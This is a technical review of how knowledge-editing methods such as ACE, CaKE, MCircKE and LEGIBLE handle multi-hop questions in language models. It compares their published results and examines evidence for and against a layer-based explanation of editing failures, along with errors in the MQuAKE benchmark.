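$$I(c) = \log p(w \mid h + c) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

For example, a neuron that raises the probability of "basketball" from 0.10 to 0.15 scores log 1.5, or about 0.41. The probabilities come from applying the unembedding matrix to a middle layer, as the logit lens does, so a neuron can score highly without affecting the final output.

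The query score is the dot product of what an earlier neuron adds and the input weights u of a later value neuron:

$$I_{\text{query}} = c \cdot u$$

A large product means the first neuron pushes the second towards activating. The score measures only this direct effect, not effects that pass through attention or another MLP layer.

To test the scores, the researchers removed neurons by setting them to zero. Removing the 1 per cent of neurons that mattered most for one type of knowledge, such as capitals or languages, reduced accuracy on questions of that type by more than 90 per cent. Removing a random 1 per cent reduced it by 9.5 per cent in GPT-J and 8.2 per cent in Qwen3-8B.

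In a second test, on two-hop questions in GPT-J, removing the top 100 query neurons in layer 16 lowered performance by 46.2 per cent, and removing those in layer 18 lowered it by 61.9 per cent. The number of active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 fell from 77 to 17, while elsewhere it fell by only 12. This supports the idea that some neurons matter because they activate others. It doesn't show that the query neurons represent the bridge entity, because removing any neurons that later layers depend on could have the same effect.

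### Which layers ACE edits

ACE adds up the neuron scores in each layer, selects the highest-scoring layers, and edits their MLP output matrices with PMET rather than editing individual neurons. It edits the value layers first, then the query layers. The researchers calculated the scores over all the multi-hop questions in the dataset and used one list of layers for each model, so ACE also edits fixed layers, although it chooses them differently.

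The paper gives two different lists of layers for GPT-J. In its analysis, the query layers are 16 to 18 and the value layers are 28 to 30, but GPT-J has only 28 layers. In the experimental settings, the layers are 3 to 8 and 26 to 28. The researchers probably used the second list, because it contains nine layers, the same number that the full method edits in another experiment.

If so, ACE in GPT-J is close to ordinary PMET plus an edit to the last three layers, and the removal test on layers 16 and 18 then involves layers that ACE doesn't edit. The choice of the last three layers is also odd, since the neuron analysis showed few value neurons in the deepest layers. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the settings list only layers 25 to 32, so ACE makes no early edit.

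It is also unclear which prompt the deep edit uses. The main text describes multi-hop prompts, as in IFMET, but the algorithm in the appendix computes the target value from a prompt for the single fact.

### ACE's results

In the main comparison, ACE's average accuracy was 46.5 per cent in GPT-J, compared with 37.0 for PMET, and 58.2 per cent in Qwen3-8B, compared with 20.8 for PMET. The table breaks the results down by the number of edited facts in the chain.

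| Edited facts | GPT-J: MEMIT | GPT-J: PMET | GPT-J: ACE | Qwen3-8B: AlphaEdit | Qwen3-8B: PMET | Qwen3-8B: ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3 | 49.3 | 45.3 | 54.6 | 28.6 | 60.2 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 48.6 | 14.1 | 59.5 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 24.3 | 36.2 | 27.5 | 12.6 | 51.6 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 17.0 | 43.3 | 27.3 | 11.2 | 47.6 |
| Average | 38.6 | 37.0 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 20.8 | 58.2 |

In GPT-J, ACE does worse than both MEMIT and PMET when only one fact in the chain has changed, and its advantage comes entirely from chains with several edits. In Qwen3-8B, ACE leads AlphaEdit by 12.7 points and PMET by 37.5. Replacing PMET with AlphaEdit inside ACE raised the averages further, to 49.2 and 61.5 per cent.

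These scores are not comparable with IFMET's direct-answer results. The researchers kept only questions that the unedited models answered reliably, so the baselines are 98.4 per cent for GPT-J and 99.2 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The main results also come from prompts that include worked examples and have the model write out its steps, so they don't depend on implicit recall. In *EngramEdit*, writing out steps raised the accuracy of the paper's own method but lowered that of three other methods on two-, three- and four-hop questions alike.

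When a model writes out its steps, its accuracy depends heavily on how well it recalls each edited fact. On direct questions, 99.8 per cent of edits to GPT-J succeeded with ACE, 81.6 per cent with PMET and 62.8 per cent with MEMIT. At these rates, if recall of each fact were independent, the model would recall all four edited facts in a chain about 99 per cent of the time with ACE, 44 per cent with PMET and 16 per cent with MEMIT. Better recall of single facts could therefore explain much of ACE's advantage on chains with several edits. The baselines may also be weaker than they should be, since GPT-J recalled 97.4 per cent of MEMIT's edits in the original MQuAKE study.

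But the choice of layers does seem to matter. PMET scored only 38.3 per cent in GPT-J when the researchers had it edit nine layers, the same number as ACE. Leaving out ACE's three most important query layers lowered its score from 46.5 to 38.8 per cent, and leaving out the two most important value layers lowered it to 34.0. The researchers did not compare ACE with IFMET, which also adds an edit to deep layers, so the results don't show whether scoring neurons finds better layers than IFMET's analysis of the bridge entity does.

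### Training on tasks that use the new fact

CaKE trains the model on short tasks instead of selecting layers. The tasks require the new fact at different points in the reasoning process, and Yao and colleagues designed them after studying how unedited models lose the bridge entity on its way to the last token.

For each edit, such as changing a person's citizenship to Japan, the training data has three parts:

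- Plain statements of the new fact, in several wordings.
- Tasks that describe the person without naming them. Three people wear red, blue and green clothes, and the model must give the citizenship of the one in green. It has to identify the person before it can use the new fact, as in a second-hop edit.
- Tasks that continue from the new object. A book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must say which page mentions the person's country of citizenship. Here the new fact comes first.

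The clothes and page numbers are temporary details, so the tasks don't teach facts that might be on the test. Another language model writes the tasks from templates. Generating them for the whole dataset cost about 20 dollars.

The training uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original matrix W fixed and learns a small correction:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B and A are narrow matrices whose product has rank at most r, and α sets the size of the correction. CaKE uses rank 8 in every layer. Unlike ROME, it computes no key or target value, and gradient descent determines where the change goes.

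The table shows accuracy in per cent on MQuAKE-CF. WISE keeps an edited copy of a late MLP layer's weights and switches to it when the input resembles an edited fact. The LoRA row shows results from training on the plain facts alone.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: single facts | Llama-3-8B: multi-hop | Qwen2.5-7B: single facts | Qwen2.5-7B: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 79.0 | 27.0 | 73.4 | 40.7 |
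| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 | 73.8 | 12.6 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 | 82.6 | 11.1 |
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 75.4 | 10.7 |
| IFMET, reimplemented | 81.9 | 23.2 | 83.7 | 25.7 |
| WISE | 38.2 | 24.0 | 41.2 | 9.8 |
| LoRA | 66.0 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 24.9 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 90.6 | 61.4 |

CaKE scores much higher than the other methods in both models. The IFMET scores are less certain than the others because its code was not public, so Yao and colleagues wrote their own version. Part of CaKE's advantage over LoRA comes from better recall of single facts. The larger Llama-3-70B gives a fairer comparison because single-fact accuracy was almost equal, at 93.5 per cent for CaKE and 93.1 for LoRA. CaKE still scored 65.4 per cent on multi-hop questions, compared with 53.2 for LoRA.

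Yao and colleagues also compared ROME, which edits an early layer, with WISE, which edits a late one, on first-hop and second-hop facts. In Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 16.7 per cent on first-hop edits and 7.8 per cent on second-hop edits, while WISE scored 49.9 and 67.4 per cent. As the layer explanation predicts, ROME did better on first-hop edits than on second-hop edits, and WISE did the reverse. But WISE also scored much higher than ROME on first-hop edits, even though editing a late layer should leave few layers for the second lookup.

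### Which questions CaKE improves

CaKE's tasks cover both uses of the new fact, but Shi later found a benefit in only one. Shi retrained CaKE with its released data and tested it on 213 questions in which an edited fact leads to an unedited one. CaKE answered 27 to 34 per cent correctly, depending on the model, compared with 30 per cent for fine-tuning on paraphrases alone.

RippleEdits shows the same pattern. On the few questions where the new object was itself the answer, CaKE scored 96 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, 20 points more than plain fine-tuning. When the new object was the bridge entity, CaKE scored 31 per cent, only 1 point more than fine-tuning.

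The page-number task may not teach the skill these questions require. Its second fact is in the prompt, so the model only has to match "Japan" to a word it has just read. To name Japan's head of state, the model must instead use "Japan" to retrieve a fact from its weights. Language models are already much better at linking facts in a prompt than at retrieving facts from their weights one after another.

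Shi also compared the hidden state at the end of the first hop with the model's state when it reads the new entity's name. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the first-hop state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23 per cent of questions before editing, 38 per cent after plain fine-tuning and 37 per cent after CaKE. Yao and colleagues had reported a stronger signal for the bridge entity after CaKE than after MEMIT or AlphaEdit, but they measured it at the last token and in one example.

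Scores on the general benchmarks in the CaKE paper barely changed after editing, but these benchmarks don't test similar facts. In Shi's test, only 25 to 39 per cent of facts with the same relation but a different subject stayed intact after a CaKE edit. Leakage may therefore explain part of CaKE's high scores on questions whose answer is the new object.

### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that the model relies on for a particular task. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced MCircKE, which finds a circuit for each multi-hop question and restricts training to the weights inside it. The method treats the model as a graph whose nodes are MLP layers and the matrices of each attention head. An edge connects two nodes when one's output contributes to the other's input.

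To find the important edges, the researchers compare the model's responses to two prompts. The clean prompt might be a question about the head of state of the country where Fernando Santos is a citizen, and the corrupted prompt replaces Santos with Lionel Messi. They then estimate how much each edge contributes to the difference in responses.

The simplest estimate of an edge's effect on the loss multiplies the change in the edge's activation by the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that activation. This fails when a component has saturated. Suppose the loss falls by one unit as an activation x rises from 0 to 1 and then stays constant. If x is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero even though changing x from 0 to 2 lowers the loss by one unit.

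MCircKE averages the gradient over several points between the two runs:

$$\phi(e) \approx \left(x_e^{\text{clean}} - x_e^{\text{corrupt}}\right)\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\left(x(k/m)\right)}{\partial x_e}$$

Here x_e is the activation on edge e, L is the loss, and x(k/m) lies a fraction k/m of the way from the corrupted run to the clean one. Zhao and colleagues use m = 5, which in the example gives the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient has size 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so its average size is 0.4. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

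The method keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores: 4,000 in GPT-2 Large, 10,000 in GPT-2 XL and 5,000 in GPT-J. It then applies LoRA to every matrix in the circuit and leaves the others unchanged. The edges only determine which matrices to train. Changing a matrix affects all of its output, including what travels along edges outside the circuit. GPT-2 Large has 720 attention heads and 36 MLP layers, so a circuit with 4,000 edges may include a large share of them.

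### What the circuits contain

Zhao and colleagues analysed circuits for 100 two-hop questions in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. MLP layers dominated up to layer 10 and stood out again around layers 17 to 22, while both attention and MLP layers had high scores from layer 29 onwards. In one example, they compared the circuit for the question chain Crysis 2 → Crytek → English with the circuit for its second hop alone. Most of the full chain's extra components were in the middle and late layers.

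They also tested whether the same attention heads are used for both hops. Starting from a corrupted run, they restored one head at a time and measured how much of the correct answer came back, first for the first-hop question and then for the full two-hop question. Of the 54 heads that restored at least 1 per cent on either question, 14 mattered mainly for the bridge entity, 9 mainly for the final answer, and 31 for both.

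The median layer was 23 for the bridge-entity heads and 31 for the final-answer heads, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). The bridge-entity heads therefore tend to come earlier, but there is no clean boundary between the two hops. The bridge-entity results come from asking the first-hop question on its own, so these heads may not function the same way inside a two-hop question.

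### MCircKE's results and controls

The table shows overall accuracy, in per cent, on questions with two to four hops. The results for most models use the corrected version of MQuAKE-CF. In these results, MCircKE trains only on the single edited fact, without CaKE's tasks.

| Model | ROME | LoRA | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 15.0 | 24.1 | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 12.5 | 25.6 | 40.5 | 49.0 |
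| GPT-J | 23.2 | 9.8 | 56.3 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0 | 31.2 | 35.4 | 46.2 |

MCircKE scores highest in every model, but it beats CaKE by only 2.9 points in GPT-J. Adding CaKE's tasks to MCircKE had mixed effects. In GPT-2 Large, accuracy rose from 41.5 to 49.3 per cent on four-hop questions but fell from 67.9 to 54.1 per cent on two-hop questions.

To check whether the circuit itself matters, Zhao and colleagues trained other sets of weights on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large.

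| Weights trained | Single facts | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| All MLP layers | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| Random edges, same number | 26.4 | 15.1 |
| Circuit | 73.2 | 67.7 |

The circuit does much better than the random edges, but training on random edges mostly failed to teach the new fact, so a low multi-hop score is unsurprising. The comparison with the whole model is more useful because single-fact recall differs by only 12 points, while multi-hop accuracy differs by 28. Restricting training to the circuit therefore seems to help, though the result doesn't show that each question needs its own circuit. Circuits for different questions overlapped far more than random sets of components of the same size, so a shared circuit might work almost as well.

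The number of edges matters more for longer chains. With 100 to 300 edges, GPT-2 Large still recalled about 62 per cent of single facts, but its accuracy on four-hop questions dropped to about 25 per cent. Adding edges beyond 2,000 made little difference.

### Circuits from the tested chain

MCircKE receives information that the other methods do not. Zhao and colleagues build the clean prompt by joining the original facts from a MQuAKE case into a multi-hop question, and the test for that case uses the same chain after the edit. For the mayor question, the method would build its circuit from a prompt such as "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", with the mayor of Madrid as the answer. It would then train the circuit on the statement that Spain's capital is Hartford.

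The circuit doesn't reveal the new answer, and the training includes no multi-hop question. But the method uses information about which relations the test will combine. In practice, an editor doesn't know whether a user will ask about the mayor, the population or the river of Spain's capital. A fair test would take the circuit from one of these questions and evaluate the edited model on the others. The overlap between circuits suggests that some of the gain would remain, but the published results don't show how much.

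Leakage is another possible explanation. In GPT-2 Large, MCircKE answered 67.9 per cent of two-hop questions correctly but recalled only 64.9 per cent of facts when asked about them one at a time. A model that combined its facts would normally do worse on the two-hop questions, although the two measures may differ in how many wordings they allow. On MQuAKE-T, MCircKE scored 98.9 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for CaKE. Zhao and colleagues checked for side effects only with two general benchmarks, which don't measure leakage. Accuracy on them changed by 0.10 and 0.24 per cent.

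After first-hop edits, the new bridge entity's median rank at the final layer improved from 1,072 to 34. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the new fact has become part of the reasoning process. But the model can't look anything up after its final layer, so the better rank may only mean that the model is more likely to give the bridge entity as its answer.

### Disagreement between the comparisons

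The published scores don't give a reliable ranking of these methods. Yao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both tested ROME, LoRA and CaKE on the same corrected version of MQuAKE-CF with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Tested by | ROME | LoRA | CaKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 8.8 | 25.9 | 63.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 39.0 | 31.2 | 35.4 |

ROME was by far the worst method in the first comparison and the best in the second. Its recall of single facts was fairly high in both, at 73.4 and 85.8 per cent, so failed edits can't explain the gap, which probably comes from differences in prompts, scoring, settings or the exact version of the model. Zhao and colleagues did not test IFMET or ACE, so no published result shows whether tracing circuits works better than either.

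### Training the bridge entity's hidden state

LEGIBLE, Shi's fine-tuning method, chooses a hidden state to change instead of a set of weights. After the Spain edit, the phrase "the capital of Spain" should produce a state like the one the model has when it reads "Hartford". LEGIBLE adds this requirement to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\|h_t(d) - e_t(o^*)\|^2}{\|e_t(o^*)\|^2}$$

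h_t(d) is the edited model's state at layer t, at the end of a description d such as "the capital of Spain". The target e_t(o*) is the original model's state at the same layer after "This is about Hartford". A similar term preserves the original states for three other subjects, such as "the capital of Portugal". LoRA adjusts weights throughout the model to meet these requirements.

The table compares the methods on the 213 questions in which an edited fact leads to an unedited one. The last column shows the share of facts about other subjects of the same relation that stayed intact after editing. All figures are in per cent.

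| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Other subjects' facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original chains | 54 | 51 | 52 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 | 26–42 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 | 25–39 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 | 93–99 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 | 46–66 |

LEGIBLE is more than twice as accurate as plain fine-tuning in all three models, and more accurate than the unedited models. Leakage can't easily explain this, because the new object is never the answer to these questions. LEGIBLE still scores 45 to 53 per cent, against 30 to 37 for the unedited models, under a stricter measure that rejects any response naming the bridge entity or the old answer. Adding CaKE's training tasks brought no clear improvement.

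Shi then replaced only the target state. Accuracy fell to 22 or 23 per cent with the vector that makes the model output the new object's name, and was 25 to 27 per cent with the vector the model uses as input for that name. The gain therefore depends on giving the bridge entity the form it has when the model reads about it, not just on adding any signal for the right name.

The score also depends on the layer at which the state is matched. Matching it where the second hop starts to read it (layer 10 in Qwen2.5-7B) gave only 57 to 59 per cent, and in Qwen2.5-7B the state had partly drifted back by layer 24. The scores in the table come from matching it where the reading ends, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B, 18 in Llama-3-8B and 26 in Qwen3-8B.

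LEGIBLE also helped in a test from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that links fictional people to real places and things. With LEGIBLE, Llama-3-8B answered 49 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 17 per cent after plain fine-tuning and 67 per cent when the question named the real entity. In the main test, however, LEGIBLE lost between a third and just over half of the facts about other subjects, far more than AlphaEdit did.

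## How well the layer explanation holds up

LEGIBLE's results suggest that the form of the bridge entity matters as well as the layer that stores the fact. The narrower layer explanation holds that a model first identifies the bridge entity, then looks up the second fact in later layers, so it misses an edit made in earlier layers that have already run. Several findings count against parts of this explanation, though most of them are open to dispute.

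### Whether the bridge entity comes first

*Layer-Order Inversion* challenges the assumed order of the hops. The researchers gave GPT-J and Llama-3-8B MQuAKE questions with two to four hops and kept those where the model got both the full question and every separate fact right. They then used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which they could decode each entity, both at the last token of the entity named in the question, such as "Barcelona", and at the last token of the question. The table shows the averages, with "bridge entity" referring to the first bridge entity in the chain.

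| Model and hops | Questions | Bridge entity, at the named entity | Bridge entity, last token | Answer, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 2 | 233 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J, 3 | 133 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J, 4 | 42 | 5.4 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, 2 | 609 | 4.6 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, 3 | 330 | 4.1 | 17.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, 4 | 275 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 4.2 |

If the model derives the answer from the bridge entity, the bridge entity should appear at the named entity before the answer appears at the last token. The averages follow this order in five of the six rows. The exception is Llama-3-8B on four-hop questions, where the answer appears an average of 1.4 layers before the bridge entity.

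Individual questions vary a good deal around the averages. Among the Llama-3-8B questions for which the researchers could decode both entities, the answer appeared strictly earlier than the other entity in 37.2 per cent of two-hop questions, 46.0 per cent of three-hop questions and 69.8 per cent of four-hop questions. This inversion is absent from two-hop questions only on average, though the paper's discussion describes them as free of it.

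Some of these early appearances are probably false. The researchers note that Patchscopes can produce random text from shallow layers, and that common names such as countries may appear by chance. Looking for the first appearance makes false matches more likely. If a common name came up by chance in 3 per cent of readings, it would appear at least once in the first ten layers 26 per cent of the time. When the researchers discarded the 90 per cent of readings least similar to the questions, the four-hop gap in Llama-3-8B shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. When they applied the same cut to each question separately, the gap shrank to 0.8, so the inversion remained with both filters but was small.

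### Whether an early answer is used

The researchers propose that shallow MLP layers recall many associated entities at once and attention in deeper layers picks out the relevant one, rather than the model working through a chain one hop at a time. This recall depends on the words read so far. By the end of the Barcelona question, "capital" and "Barcelona" together might bring up "Madrid" before the model has identified Spain. The researchers compare this early recall to intuition, since it can favour an answer without a complete chain of reasoning.

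Even if "Madrid" can be decoded from an early layer, the model may not use it there. To test whether it does, the researchers took an activation from a run in which noise hid the named entity, put it into a normal run, and measured how far the correct answer's probability fell. In GPT-J, early-layer activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the named entity, especially in longer chains. In Llama-3-8B, they mattered much less. So the model with the clearest inversion also seems to depend least on its early-layer activations at the last few tokens.

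The GPT-J result is stronger evidence, but it doesn't distinguish an early answer from an ordinary two-step lookup either. The replacement removes everything the last tokens have picked up about the named entity, including whatever a two-step lookup would use.

Zhang and colleagues also found direct evidence that GPT-J uses the bridge entity. When they suppressed "Spain" at the last token in layers 17 to 19, the answer became less likely. This supports the layer explanation for at least some two-hop questions, although a fall in average probability doesn't show how many. Models could use both routes, with the direct one contributing more for long chains or in weak models.

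The early appearance of the bridge entity may be a bigger problem for editing than the early appearance of the answer. On two-hop questions in GPT-J, the bridge entity can be decoded at the position of the named entity around layer 4, before most of the layers that PMET edits have run. This estimate, from Patchscopes, may be too early. But if it is right, timing can't fully explain the failure in GPT-J, and a mismatch between keys must contribute.

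The recall account predicts the same failure for a different reason, since the model doesn't need the edited key when the context brings up "Madrid" directly. The researchers therefore suggest that editors stop deriving keys only from the subject's name. They also recommend looking more closely at what attention layers store. Disturbing deep attention outputs at the last token clearly affected the answer, and the effect grew with the number of hops, yet most editing methods change only MLP layers.

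### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Even if researchers find the layers a model uses to recall a fact, those may not be the best layers to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, the researchers restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, which is a version of causal tracing, and recorded how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then edited the same fact with ROME at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new object's probability it achieved:

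$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o^*) - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}$$

If tracing finds the right place to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts traced most strongly to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could still change them at layer 6.

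ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28, so most of the variation must lie between layer 28 and the rest. That left little for tracing results to predict. However, the researchers found the same lack of a relationship when they scored reworded prompts and similar subjects, tested GPT-2 XL, and edited with MEMIT and fine-tuning. They also tried tasks closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tasks and methods, tracing explained at most 3.2 per cent more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

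The researchers suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do, and that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. This is weaker evidence against an explanation based on depth than it seems, because their test asked only for the new object after a prompt that names the subject. ROME searches for a vector that produces this output, and it can find one at nearly any depth as long as some layers remain to carry the information to the last token.

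A two-hop question also requires the new fact at a depth where the model can use it, so success on direct prompts doesn't show where an edit should go. When He and colleagues moved a ROME edit from layer 5 to layer 20, it still succeeded on 94 to 100 per cent of direct prompts, but two-hop accuracy fell when the edited fact was the first hop and rose when it was the second.

The localisation result weakens a common argument for the layer explanation, that the old fact must have been stored in layers 16 to 20 because IFMET's edits there improve second-hop accuracy. If an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere, its success doesn't show where that fact was stored. IFMET's gain supports only the weaker claim that a new fact is useful in those layers.

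A stricter test would apply the same design to two-hop questions. For each question, a researcher would find the layer at which the unedited model identifies the bridge entity, then write the new fact into different layers and see which layer works best. If depth is the cause, questions whose bridge entity is identified in later layers should need edits in later layers. He and colleagues compared layers using averages over all questions, so their results can't show whether this holds for individual questions.

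### When the model writes out its steps

Writing out the steps should remove the problem of depth, because the model then names Spain before it looks up the capital. In GPT-J, however, the benefit was small. The table shows, in percentages, how GPT-J answered 786 questions with edits at the end of the chain when it wrote out its steps.

| Model | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 47.3 | 7.8 |
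| PMET | 43.2 | 11.9 |
| IFMET | 26.3 | 35.2 |

PMET's 11.9 per cent is up from 6.5 per cent for direct answers. But the unedited model already gives the new answer 7.8 per cent of the time, so the edit adds only about 4 points. It also lowers the rate of old answers by about 4 points.

GPT-J's weakness at reasoning explains why the unedited model scores only 47.3 per cent, but not why the edited model scores so much lower. If the edited model were just losing track of its steps, it should give many different wrong answers, but it gives the old answer nearly as often as before. As a rough guide, PMET made the new object more probable than the old one on about 86 per cent of reworded direct prompts in a related test. If the edit worked as reliably inside written steps, and each chain had one edited fact, we would expect the new answer about 40 per cent of the time.

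Long chains account for part of the shortfall. Across all positions of the edit in the chain, PMET with written steps scored 26.7 per cent on two-hop questions, 12.8 on three-hop and 11.7 on four-hop. But even on two-hop questions, it scored well below the unedited model's 48.9 per cent.

The model may also skip steps it should write. It might answer "The capital is Madrid" without naming Spain, which leaves the edit with nothing to act on. Scoring only the final answer can't detect this. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced a stricter measure that counts an answer only if every intermediate answer also matches the correct chain, but the measure works only when the model states those answers in a fixed format.

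Editing may also change which reasoning steps the model writes. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) compares reasoning paths before and after an edit on 300 MQuAKE questions. Ideally, an edit would change only the facts, and the similarity between the paths would be close to 1.00. None of the methods tested, including MEMIT, exceeded 0.65.

Another possible explanation is that there is a deep copy, but naming the subject is not enough. When the model reaches "The capital of Spain is", its last token can still draw on the original question and the earlier steps, so deep layers may retrieve "Madrid" just as they do without written steps. This would explain why IFMET's deep edit helps so much here, although that edit may also simply strengthen "Hartford" everywhere.

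An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the edited model the correct steps up to "The capital of Spain is" and letting it finish. If it usually wrote "Hartford", the problem would be in the steps the model writes for itself. If it wrote "Madrid", the context would be causing the model to return to the old fact.

*EngramEdit*'s edits depend on the written name by design. The model looks up stored vectors using short sequences of tokens, such as "of Alex", and an edit to a vector has no effect unless its sequence appears in the text. The method also trains each edit on several wordings of the fact, and 97.0 per cent of its edits carried over to unseen wordings on CounterFact. Its high accuracy with written steps suggests that an edit tied to a name can work well once the model writes that name, if the edit is reliable in new contexts. PMET's poor result may be due more to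 edits that are unreliable in new contexts than to their depth.

### Edited reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before every answer, so a shallow edit should have many chances to affect the result. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They let the model generate complete answers and had another language model judge them. "Portability" covers questions that follow from the edited fact, including ones that use another name for an entity or reverse the relation, so it is broader than multi-hop accuracy. SCR puts relevant facts in the prompt instead of changing the weights. All figures are percentages.

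| Method | Edited fact, one edit | Portability, one edit | Edited fact, many edits in sequence | Portability, many edits in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 8.9 | 46.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 41.9 | 90.0 | 45.3 |

After a single ROME edit, the model gave the new fact only 36.0 per cent of the time when asked for it directly. The layer explanation can't account for this, because a direct question names the subject and needs only one lookup. A general inability to use new facts can't account for it either, since the same model scored 85.0 per cent when the fact was in its prompt.

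In individual cases, Ren and colleagues found that an edited model could produce the right next token, but then drift back to the old fact as its reasoning continued. Sometimes the model also generated a false explanation that made its answer seem consistent. They don't report how often this happened, but a long chain of reasoning could plausibly expose a weak edit. If the model recalled the new fact correctly 90 per cent of the time, it would get five independent recalls all right only 59 per cent of the time. Real recalls aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat what it has already written, but it may also detect a conflict and "correct" itself.

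The type of model also seems to matter. After sequential edits with AlphaEdit, the reasoning model output the edited fact 46.0 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long reasoning by default. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning causes the lower rate.

Checking only final answers can also make an edit look better than it is. *CRANE* (2026), which studies reasoning models that process images as well as text, points out that standard tests never inspect the reasoning. It proposes separate scores for whether the reasoning supports the answer and whether it uses the right intermediate entity. Such scores would show whether a model that answers "Hartford" used Spain as the intermediate entity.

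### Errors in MQuAKE

Much of the evidence for and against the layer explanation comes from MQuAKE, a benchmark with many errors. In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built the benchmark, audited the 3,000-question subset that most papers use. Two of the problems they found matter most for weight editing.

One is that edits from different cases can conflict. An edit in one case may change a fact that another case assumes is unedited, so the official answer to the second case becomes wrong. The number of affected cases depends on how many cases a researcher edits at once:

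| Cases edited together | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a wrong official answer | 0 | 14 | 265 | 619 | 998 |

*DeepEdit* (2024) had already reported the 998 conflicts and removed those cases. The conflicts affect results for large batches, such as Zhang and colleagues' tests with 1,000 and 3,000 cases edited together. They don't affect the main comparisons of first-hop and second-hop edits, in which both Zhang and colleagues and He and colleagues edited one case at a time.

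The other problem also affects single edits. In 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain. One case is meant to be about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but the wordings are only about Mohler's own religion. If an edit changes his employer, a model whose answer stays the same is giving a sensible answer to the question as written, but the benchmark counts it as a failure and as a return to the old answer.

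This fault inflates how often edited models give the old answer, a measure that supports the layer explanation, but it can't account for the whole pattern. If faulty questions are as common among edits at the end of the chain as elsewhere, they make up about 22 per cent of that group, while PMET left the old answer in place for 41.9 per cent. The fault also doesn't affect Zhang and colleagues' logit-lens analysis, because they built its prompts from templates.

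Correcting the benchmark can change scores a lot. The audit team tested two methods that keep edits outside the model, using Vicuna-7B and 1,000 edited cases. Their own method, GWalk, rose from 36.1 per cent on the original questions to 57.4 per cent on the corrected ones, while MeLLo rose only from 14.4 to 14.6 per cent. Errors in the benchmark's answers lower a good method's score more than a poor one's, so the original benchmark can understate the gap between two methods.

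Several versions of MQuAKE are now in use. The benchmark's creators released a second version that removes the conflicts between edited cases but keeps the incomplete questions. The audit team's main correction hides conflicting edits while the model answers. This is impossible once the edits are in the weights, so the team made a separate set of 6,334 cases for methods that change weights. Two papers that report results on a "corrected" MQuAKE may therefore have used different questions.

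### Comparing results across papers

Differences in prompts can matter even more than differences between versions. MQuAKE includes only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact. Yet when *Layer-Order Inversion* tested GPT-J on 2,877 questions, the model failed both the full question and at least one of its separate facts in 1,627 cases. The model was the same, so the prompts or the scoring must have changed which facts it appeared to recall. Studies that keep only the questions their model answers correctly will therefore use different, and probably easier, sets of questions.

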